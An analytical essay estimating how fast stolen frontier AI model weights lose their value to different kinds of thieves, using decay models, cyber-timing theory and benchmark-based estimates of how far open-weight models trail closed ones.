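# How quickly a stolen frontier AI model loses its value

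## What a thief gets and why its value falls

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between the model's artificial neurons. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output improves, which is slow and expensive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting file is small enough to copy. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, needs roughly 1.56 terabytes of memory, according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips.

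Security researchers worry about weights in particular because they are expensive to make but easy to copy. The research organisation RAND (2024) singled them out because they combine everything a developer has spent on computing power, data and research. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights. Any estimate of how long stolen weights would stay valuable therefore has to rely on indirect evidence from prices, test scores and what happened to models that leaked or that their developers gave away.

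### How people use and compare models

Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or parts of words. RAND's rule of thumb is that three words make about four tokens. Most customers don't have a copy of the model they use. They send text over the internet to a machine that runs it and pay by the token. According to Thunder Compute, hosted access to Kimi K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so a 3,000-word answer costs about six cents.

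A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through such a service, while an open-weight model is one that anybody may download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines open-weight models more strictly, requiring the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it. A frontier model is one whose capability is at or near the highest of any model at the time, and the leading frontier models are closed.

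Comparisons between models rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Some organisations combine many benchmarks into a single index. The scores are useful, but Bengio and colleagues warn that many common tests are out of date or contaminated, meaning the questions appeared in the training data, and that systems often do worse in real use than in testing. Private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, reduce contamination.

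Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It is cheap, and some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples. Because it needs an existing teacher, distillation cannot by itself push the frontier forward, but Bengio and colleagues note that it can spread advanced capabilities quickly, even from closed models. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Unlike someone who steals a model's weights, a distiller gets only an imitation of the model.

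### What the file gives, and what it leaves behind

Someone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model as often as they like without paying the developer. A company that serves a closed model can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy running elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the same loss of control over models released on purpose, where the developer can no longer trace how people use the model and malicious users can remove its safety features with further training. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, expects thieves to do the same, and names mass surveillance and weapons development among the possible uses.

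A thief who steals a model's file still needs chips to run it. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, recommends clusters of 64 or more AI accelerators for serving that model in production, according to the hosting company Northflank. A thief with modest needs could manage with fewer. But Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that newer models often reach their best results by doing far more computation per question. If that trend continues, a thief who ran a stolen model at the scale of a leading service would spend much more on running it than its developer had spent on training it.

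The thief also does not get the developer's later work. After launch, companies keep fine-tuning a model, connect it to new sources of information, and build software that lets it plan and use tools. The stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief has people who can improve it.

A thief who takes only the weights also misses most of the knowledge of how to build such a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights, which an adversary can use immediately, from training methods and design know-how, which would help it build further models. That knowledge is scattered across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. Weights can still reveal some of the techniques behind them. Banerjee thinks they show the architecture and not much else, unless the developer trained the model on its own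 internal documents, in which case a thief might extract secrets by asking the model for them. He adds that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too.

It seems safe to assume that a competent thief ends up with a working model. A thief who could reach the weights could probably reach the code as well, according to one contributor to the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, and RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights. The weights alone might be hard to run, though the contributor thought that scenario unrealistic. The same contributor guessed that reconstructing an unknown design could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual it was, which is too wide a range to be a useful estimate.

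### Why an unchanged file loses value

A working stolen model will write the same code and solve the same problems in five years as on the first day, although its knowledge of current events will be out of date. It loses value because the alternatives get better or cheaper, which happens in three ways.

One reason a stolen model loses value is that prices fall. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A stolen copy of o1 would therefore have saved its holder much less money in February 2025 than in December 2024. How much less depends on whether R1 was as good as o1 in practice, and there is reason to doubt that it was. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They judge that the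 open-weight models of summer 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks for which customers pay Anthropic.

A stolen model also loses value as better models are released. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it by then. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), which gives this chronology, compares frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure" whose owners must earn their money back before something better arrives. By Christmas, someone who had stolen GPT-5 at launch would have had a worse model than those available to any paying customer.

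Finally, open-weight models catch up. On 17 June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach that level, had done so 3.4 months earlier, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). From then on, judging by that index, a stolen GPT-5.4 offered no advantage over a free download. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, was still well ahead at 60.

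The three causes overlap. R1 was an open-weight model, so its release both lowered the price and narrowed the gap, and developers can use a new closed model's outputs to train the next open one. But the causes do not affect every thief equally, because a better closed model doesn't help a thief who cannot get access to it.

### Capability, earnings and advantage

Discussions of stolen models often conflate what the model can do, what it earns for its developer, and what the thief gets from it that they could not have had otherwise.

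A model's absolute value is what it can do, and this stays roughly constant. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during GPT-5's four months as its flagship, counting all of its products. That sum overstates the file's value to a thief, because the revenue also depended on an established customer base, a sales operation and about $4 billion worth of inference. A thief could not easily take over the business either. Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia would lack the chips and economies of scale to undercut OpenAI's prices, so selling public access to a stolen model would not pay. He thinks a model that nobody else has yet put on sale might be an exception, but he expects that the victim would then release it and win on price. As an indication of the scale involved, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and related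 infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026.

The thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the substitute, which is the best model the thief could have used without stealing. Suppose a group had stolen Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when its only alternative was GLM-5.2. Fable 5 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index and GLM-5.2 scored 51, so the group would have gained nine points. Thunder Compute reports that Kimi K3 later scored 57. If that score and Fable 5's come from the same version of the index, the group's advantage would have shrunk to three points, even though the stolen model was as good as before. Index points don't measure money or damage, and three points could still matter a great deal if they let the group complete a task it would otherwise fail.

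Another way to value stolen weights is by the training cost the thief avoids. Ord uses this measure and notes that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model had been falling about fourfold a year, or halving every six months. The measure suits a thief who would otherwise have trained an equivalent model. For anyone else, the avoided cost is at most an upper limit on the weights' value, because nobody needs to pay for training when an equally good model is available to download or rent. The discussion below covers only the stolen model's advantage over the substitute, and the substitute depends on who the thief is.

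### Three thieves and their substitutes

A criminal group that wants help with hacking, and that closed services turn away, can instead use the best open-weight model it can run, with the safeguards removed. Stealing a frontier model gains it only the difference in capability between the two, which narrows with each new open-weight release. New closed models don't affect the stolen model's value to the group while it is locked out of them, but if it can get access with false accounts, the theft is worth less. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that misuse of the largest open-weight models is a danger mainly from well-resourced actors, since serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial compute and expertise. The same is true of a stolen frontier model, so a poorly equipped gang may be unable to exploit either. For a group that can, the advantage probably lasts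 only months, since Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. That may still be long enough for a group planning a single destructive act, which doesn't need a model that stays ahead.

A firm that can buy access, by contrast, can use whatever closed model is on the market, very likely including the one it stole. The theft therefore gives it no extra capability even on the first day, except where the provider's safeguards would have refused its requests. It could still save money. According to figures that Sevilla and colleagues collected, OpenAI reportedly spent about $4.5 billion in 2025 on inference for paying users, against revenue of about $13.1 billion. A thief who ran the model as cheaply as OpenAI could thus save up to two thirds of the price. Few firms could run it that cheaply. Even to come close, they would have to keep expensive chips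 busy around the clock, and they would be taking a serious legal risk for a discount. Once a successor goes on sale, the firm must also choose between its old copy and a better model at full price.

A state with good AI developers of its own has the best substitute for a stolen model, because it can use their strongest models, including unreleased ones. China is the obvious example. Its leading AI companies are much poorer than their American rivals, and six of them together earn about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Yet CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers say China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing the capability gap with the United States. If the US agencies are right about distillation, Chinese firms can already copy some of the abilities of frontier models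 without taking any weights. A state in China's position would therefore gain less from stealing a model that is already on sale. Other governments might pay a thief $100 million or more for frontier weights, but Banerjee doubts that the weights are worth much on the margin if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

He sees more value in an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research. His hypothetical example is a future OpenAI model, used only inside the company, that makes research five times as fast. A state that stole it could speed up its own laboratories' research by the same amount, and could keep what they built with it even after the model was outdated.

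## Modelling how the value of a stolen model declines

A thief's gain in any month is the worth of what they can do with the stolen model, minus the worth of what they could have done with the substitute, minus the extra cost of running the stolen one. The total value of the theft is the sum of these monthly gains from first use until the gain reaches zero:

total value = sum of (worth with stolen model − worth with substitute − extra running cost)

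Suppose a group could do $500,000 worth of work a month with a stolen model and $300,000 worth with the best free downloadable model, but using the stolen model cost an extra $50,000 a month in chips and staff. The group's gain would start at $150,000 a month.

The extra running cost depends on the substitute. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on using AI to find software flaws, points out that running open weights replaces a service's fees with spending on computing power, engineering, maintenance and checking. The same goes for stolen weights. If the substitute is also a downloaded model, the thief would bear most of these costs either way, so only the difference counts. If the substitute is a paid service, the extra cost can be negative, because the thief avoids the fee.

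### Three shapes of decline

Let A be the starting gain per month, L the number of months until the substitute matches the stolen model, and d the delay between the theft and first use. For now, assume that the theft happens on the day of release, so L equals the lag. The formulas treat time as continuous.

If the gain stays at A until the match and then drops to zero, the thief collects A for L − d months, a total of A(L − d).

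If the gain falls in a straight line from A to zero over L months, it equals A(L − d)/L when the thief starts after d months. The total gain is the area of a triangle with that height and a base of L − d months, or A(L − d)²/(2L).

If the gain starts at A per month and halves every h months, it never reaches zero, but the total is finite. Without a delay, the total is A·h/ln 2, or about 1.44·A·h. A delay of d months multiplies this total by 2^(−d/h).

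The table uses a lag of six months for the first two shapes and a half-life of three months for the exponential. The six-month lag is close to Barry's finding, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by six to seven months.

| Shape | Value with no delay | Value after a two-month delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant until matched | 6A | 4A | 33% |
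| Straight-line decline | 3A | 1.33A | 56% |
| Exponential decline | 4.33A | 2.73A | 37% |

A slow start removes the largest share of the model's value in the straight-line case, because the thief misses the most valuable months. The absolute loss is largest in the constant case, at 2A, because there was more value to lose.

Running costs can cancel the stolen model's advantage before the substitute catches up. In the example above, that advantage starts at $200,000 a month before running costs. If it falls in a straight line over six months while the extra running cost stays at $50,000 a month, the gain reaches zero after four and a half months, and the theft is worth about $338,000 instead of $450,000. The exponential formula overstates the value by more. If the advantage halves every three months, it equals the extra running cost after six months, and the total is about $349,000, whereas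 A·h/ln 2 would give $649,000. That formula is correct only if the gain after running costs halves at a steady rate.

### Which uses follow which shape

The constant shape suits tasks that a model either can or cannot do. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe performance thresholds, levels at which a model becomes useful for something new. In their example, a language model can't power a chatbot until it can write coherent sentences. If a criminal group needs a model that can complete a particular attack, a substitute that can do only most of it is little help. The stolen model keeps its full value for that purpose until another model crosses the threshold.

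A straight-line decline fits a thief with a large and varied workload. As the substitute improves, it becomes good enough for more of the tasks, and the stolen model loses its advantage on them. This assumes that the substitute improves steadily and that the tasks are spread evenly across levels of difficulty. If most of them are easy, the advantage will disappear much sooner. Pilz and colleagues note that some tasks have a ceiling beyond which better performance hardly matters, such as reading handwritten digits, where accuracy has exceeded 99% since the early 2000s. Once the substitute reaches the ceiling, the stolen model's higher score on a general index no longer matters for that task.

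There is good evidence that an exponential curve suits a model that competes for customers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies, and measured each model's share of revenue there from its fourth week on sale. The typical frontier model lost half of its share within twelve weeks, three quarters within twenty, and about 96% within a year. The curve fits well, since halving every twelve weeks would leave 5% after a year.

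Zhang and colleagues argue that an unchanged model loses share because customers are very sensitive to capability and rivals keep improving. They measure capability in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely models differ from one another. An advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a model's share about fifteenfold, and the frontier advances by roughly one standard deviation each year. An unchanged model therefore loses about the same proportion of its remaining share each week. They multiply the sensitivity of demand by the growth in rivals' capability to predict a half-life of about 13 weeks.

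A frontier model's share of programming use halves in nine weeks. Its share halves in 15 weeks in science, 22 in legal work and 29 in role-play, but shows no measurable decline in translation. The formula predicted a decline in translation too, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it was hidden because customers were still adopting the models for most of the first year. Even steady sales would not mean that a stolen model had a lasting advantage. If customers stay with an old model because any recent one translates well enough, a thief could use a free one.

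With a half-life of twelve weeks, A·h/ln 2 gives total revenue equal to about 17 weeks at the starting rate. Zhang and colleagues get a higher figure of 0.40 years, or 21 weeks, if the market doesn't grow, partly because they also count the first weeks on sale. But OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so models that were still on sale after a year earned almost as many dollars as before. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, and companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly. These figures all measure a developer's earnings, so they are most relevant to a thief who wants to sell access.

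### The length of the window

Thieves do not always strike on release day. To allow for this, count months from the release, so that the substitute catches up in month L. A thief who takes the model three months after release and needs one month to get it running starts in month four. With a lag of six months, that leaves two. A thief who takes the same model two months before release, and also needs a month, starts one month before the public does and has seven. In general:

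window = lag + months stolen before release − months stolen after release − months needed to get the model running

If the result is zero or less, the thief never has a better model than the substitute.

The lag must be for the substitute available to the thief. A firm that can buy access has a lag of zero, so apart from any saving in fees, it benefits from the theft only if it has the stolen model running before release.

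A thief with a shorter window also tends to gain less in each month. In the straight-line case, the thief who starts in month four has a third of the six-month window but gets only a ninth of the value, 0.33A instead of 3A.

How long it takes to get a stolen model running depends on how the work is organised. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic analysis of when to release models, distinguishes the date someone obtains the weights from the date they can use them effectively. When tasks must be done in sequence, their durations add up, but tasks that can be done in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. If finding chips takes three weeks and adapting software takes five, a thief who can do both at once will be ready in five weeks instead of eight.

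### Whether to use the model at once

The analysis so far has assumed that the thief uses the model as soon as possible, but secret resources are sometimes better used later. Someone who knows of an undiscovered flaw in a rival's software might save it for a war, since using it could alert the victim. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) sets out when it is better to wait.

In their model, the holder knows what is at stake today but only the range of what might be at stake later. Persistence, P, is the probability that the resource will still work next year if the holder doesn't use it now. Stealth, S, is the probability that it will still work next year if the holder does. The holder chooses a threshold and uses the resource whenever the stakes are at least that high. If p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G the average gain from use, and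 w the discount applied to next year's gains, the value of the resource is

V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with an example in which the roll of a fair die sets the stakes each year. They set w at 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence. When persistence is 0.1, the best policy is to use the resource every year, which gives a value of 3.66, compared with 1.09 for waiting for a six. When persistence is 1, an unused resource never expires, and the best policy is to wait for a four or higher.

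A stolen model has low persistence because its advantage ends when another model matches it, even though the file survives. If a match takes six months to arrive on average and is equally likely to arrive at any time, the stolen model has about a 14% chance of still being ahead after a year. Software flaws can last much longer. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that researchers independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years.

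Stealth also favours using a stolen model over holding it back. A victim who discovers an attack can fix the flaw it exploited, but can't disable a stolen model on someone else's computer. Using the model therefore does little to shorten its useful life, unless that use exposes the theft and the authorities seize the machines. If stealth equals persistence, the second term in the denominator disappears, and the best policy is to use the model at every opportunity.

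A state would gain from saving a stolen model for a crisis only if the crisis were very close and its stakes very high. Axelrod and Iliev find that rare, very high stakes favour patience, and they illustrate this with payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. But putting a persistence of 0.1 and a stealth of 0.05 into their formula gives a value of 11.0 for using the resource every year and 5.8 for waiting for the payoff of 32. They recommend that criminals and terrorists, whose stakes are roughly constant, use a resource as soon and for as long as possible.

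Axelrod and Iliev's closest historical parallel is Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It relied on four undiscovered flaws, any of which somebody might have found, but its designers hid it well. The theory predicts early use in such a case, and Stuxnet's operators apparently did use it early. The parallel isn't exact, because Axelrod and Iliev assume that a resource either works or doesn't, which matches the constant shape. With a gradual decline, the thief loses some of the model's value by waiting, even if the model is still ahead when the opportunity comes, so the case for immediate use is stronger.

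### Why the developer keeps its lead and the thief does not

Pilz and colleagues explain why the same technical progress can make a stolen copy of a model worthless without hurting the company that developed the model. As chips get cheaper and training methods more efficient, each dollar spent on training buys more performance. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets better models over time.

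The access effect improves the models a thief could get without stealing, and the performance effect lets the developer build a successor. A thief who has only the stolen file benefits from the access effect like everyone else, but the file itself doesn't improve. The gap between the leading developer and its followers can therefore stay the same for years, even if each stolen model loses its advantage within months.

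Someone who steals a model doesn't have to wait for training costs to fall. In an illustration by Pilz and colleagues, a large developer reaches a new capability first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and an individual reaches it last. The individual would therefore gain the most time by stealing the large developer's model. But Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that people can use only the AI models they have trained themselves. In practice, a single open-weight release can end the wait for everyone with enough hardware to run it, and the advantage from theft then ends on the same day for the individual and the company.

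A thief who also learns how to build frontier models might keep an advantage for longer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier model loses value at a continuous rate of 3.2 a year, a half-life of about eleven weeks. A developer's lead in capability, which it carries into its next models, shrinks at only 0.5 to 0.7 a year, a half-life of 12 to 17 months. The developers with those leads have the staff and chips to keep advancing, so a thief would need these as well.

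### The adaptation buffer

Potential victims are preparing during the months in which a thief is ahead. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Pilz and colleagues earlier described a similar "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users.

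Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the moving frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. Restricting a fixed capability gets harder every year because the capability becomes cheaper to reproduce. She therefore prefers to use the time before it is widely available to improve cyberdefences, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Forecasting the capability sooner or delaying its wide availability can lengthen this buffer.

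Theft shortens the buffer that defenders have to prepare for a new capability. Suppose developers predict a capability two months before releasing the model that has it, and open-weight models match it six months after release. Without theft, defenders have eight months to prepare. If a group steals the model on release day and gets it running a month later, defenders have only three months before that group can use it. The remaining five months, before open-weight models match the capability, are the thief's window. Getting the model running sooner would lengthen that window and shorten defenders' preparation by the same amount.

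Preparation by defenders can also make the stolen model less useful. The calculation above leaves this out by assuming that the gain shrinks only because the substitute improves. A model that is good at finding software flaws, for example, is worth less once its targets have fixed those flaws. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) says a six-month lag could be useful for this reason, though it adds that much depends on who counts as a defender.

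Commey points out that giving defenders early access to a model creates a head start only if they finish deploying protection before adversaries obtain an equivalent and before public release. Commey assumes as a baseline that sophisticated adversaries need a little over a year on average to get a substitute, by theft or other means. If defenders need six months on average and public release comes after six months, in the model they have about a 52% chance of finishing first.

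### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows on the day of a theft how long it will take for a substitute to appear. Commey treats this lag as random, with several independent routes to a substitute, any of which may produce one first. If an open-weight match would take six months on average and another route twelve, the first of the two would arrive after four months on average. The calculation assumes that no common shock, such as a published discovery, speeds up several routes at once.

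Uncertainty about the lag particularly affects the constant case. If the lag is random and averages six months, a thief who needs two months to set up has a 28% chance of getting nothing. On average the theft is still worth 4.3A, slightly more than the 4A for a fixed lag, because a late match increases the thief's gain but an early one can't reduce it below zero. The average lag can also change. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in hacking at 4–7 months in July 2026, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

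Capability can also jump. AISI reports that two closed models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances it had seen on long hacking tasks. Stealing a model just after such a jump would give a larger starting gain than the usual trend suggests. A jump in the substitute's capability would shrink the thief's advantage and could end the window suddenly. Toner worries that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Such a technique would help the thief at least as much as it would help defenders. The thief might be able to apply it to the stolen copy and so keep some of the advantage.

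The largest omission is probably what the thief keeps after the stolen model loses its value. Stolen documents, access to a network, or a new model trained with the old one's help can all remain valuable. Commey's analysis counts persistent harms separately as a one-off loss, and the thief's lasting gains should be treated similarly. If a state spent three months using Banerjee's hypothetical model, which makes research five times as fast, it would complete fifteen months of research and still be a year ahead of its own schedule when everyone else got an equally good model.

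## How far open-weight models trail on general benchmarks

For a thief who can't use closed services, how long a stolen model stays valuable depends mostly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and estimates of that lag vary widely. When DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro in late April 2026, the company's own tests implied that the model was about two months behind the best closed models, while the US government's tests implied about eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests people use and what they count as matching a closed model.

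### Measuring the lag with a capabilities index

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It compared the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The original GPT-4 scores 126 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. For each score that both kinds of model had reached, Epoch AI counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it.

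Individual cases varied far more than that. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. But Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model and only a month old. The gap stayed closed for seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

Epoch AI changed its method for the next estimate, in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The time between the two dates is that day's lag, and the published figure is the average of the daily lags.

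Epoch AI tests whether one model is significantly better than another by resampling its data. It draws benchmark scores at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates every model's ECI from the new sample. It repeats this many times, and an open-weight model counts as matching a closed one if it has the higher ECI in at least 5% of the recalculations.

The 5% rule can shorten the lag considerably. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. Suppose there were only three closed models: GPT-5 (150.0), Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3, released on 5 February 2026). Going by the plain scores, Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so the last day without a better closed model was 17 November and the lag is five months. If Kimi K2.6 also beats Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of the recalculations, but not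 Opus 4.6, that day moves to 4 February and the lag falls to two and a half months.

Under the 5% rule, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months from January to May 2026. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. This stricter rule is the better guide to how long a stolen model stays ahead. The 5% rule can count an open-weight model as level even if it loses 19 out of 20 comparisons, and a thief with the closed model would probably still have an advantage at that point.

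The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag has grown. Four months is well inside the earlier estimate's confidence interval, and the two measures differ slightly, since the first averages over levels of capability and the second over days. The gap in scores also grew only slightly, from 7 points to 8.

### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old (CAISI, 2026). It also found that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months.

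To combine its tests, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. Exam boards can use it to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is, working only from a record of who got what right. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

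p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ has a 50% chance of success. In general, a model's odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) are e^(θ − δ). The formula implies that the ratio of two models' odds is the same on every task, because δ cancels out and leaves only the difference between their abilities.

CAISI fitted the formula to results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas. It ran V4 Pro on nine of those benchmarks. The table shows each model's percentage scores and, in the last row, its estimated ability.

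| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public code | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
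| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| Estimated ability, in points | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

An extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12 times as high. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and 58% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time. Each ability estimate has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true odds ratio could plausibly be from 10 to 16.

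The ratios are smaller in the raw scores, where GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 4.4 times V4 Pro's on ARC-AGI-2 and 1.5 times on SWE-Bench Verified. This is partly because benchmarks include easy tasks that both models solve and hard ones that both fail, which brings their average scores closer together. The formula also gives each model a single ability for everything from hacking to algebra, although V4 Pro is far behind in some subjects and almost level in others, so a thief can't count on a twelvefold advantage on any particular job.

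DeepSeek's own results look much better. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro roughly matches Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old when it came out. But ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quotes the text of DeepSeek's technical report as putting the model "3 to 6 months behind" the frontier, and adds that the gap feels larger than that.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

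Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three of the nine benchmarks produce most of the gap, and that each of the three has a weakness. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest. It scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't check it.

The scores support the first part of this objection. On the three disputed benchmarks, Opus 4.6 averages 56% and V4 Pro 41%. On the other six, Opus 4.6 averages 87% and V4 Pro 88%. Both models score at least 90% on four of those six, which leaves little room for a difference, so the similar averages are weak evidence that V4 Pro has caught up with Opus 4.6, a model less than three months older. The three disputed benchmarks may dominate the result because they are harder.

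Brand and Lambert also think the tests are too simple. In coding tasks, the model gets a command line, a basic loop and a fixed budget of tokens. Real users run models inside purpose-built software such as Claude Code, and developers train their models to work with it. Better software would probably help closed models as well as open ones, so it isn't clear whether the simple tests overstate or understate the lag. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

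The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that a US government body probably has a political agenda. It notes that the American lead widens over time on the government's chart but stays fairly steady on the Artificial Analysis index.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results, which is good evidence against the charge that it picked convenient tests. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The benchmarks may still not be a fair sample of what people use AI for, and a different set chosen just as honestly could have shown a lag of five months or ten.

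A later evaluation found a lag of six months, down from eight. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Some of the decrease in lag could be due to a change in the tests. The July report lists no score on ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst results, and adds a new hacking benchmark. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro's 44%.

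The July report also uses a slightly different rule for its scale, in which every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. By that rule, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro would mean odds about 14 times as high, instead of 12.

### Public and private benchmarks

Another way to measure the lag is to take each benchmark separately and count the time between the first closed model crossing a score threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. The thresholds are usually 5 percentage points apart. For example, DeepSeek R1 passed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had passed 4.3 months earlier.

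Across about 110 such crossings, the results in spring 2026 put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on eight with private questions.

A likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to public tests. Epoch AI considers this plausible and lists it as a reason its own figure of four months may be too low. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can build training exercises that closely resemble the tasks in a public benchmark, which does not require copying the answers. The model then improves more at that kind of task than at anything else.

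The estimate of 8 to 10 months may overstate the gap for a few reasons. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often rent Chinese models from other hosting companies rather than use the developers' own services. Some of those companies run the models badly, which lowers their scores. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped closed models. Closed models also tend to be tested more often, which gives them more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

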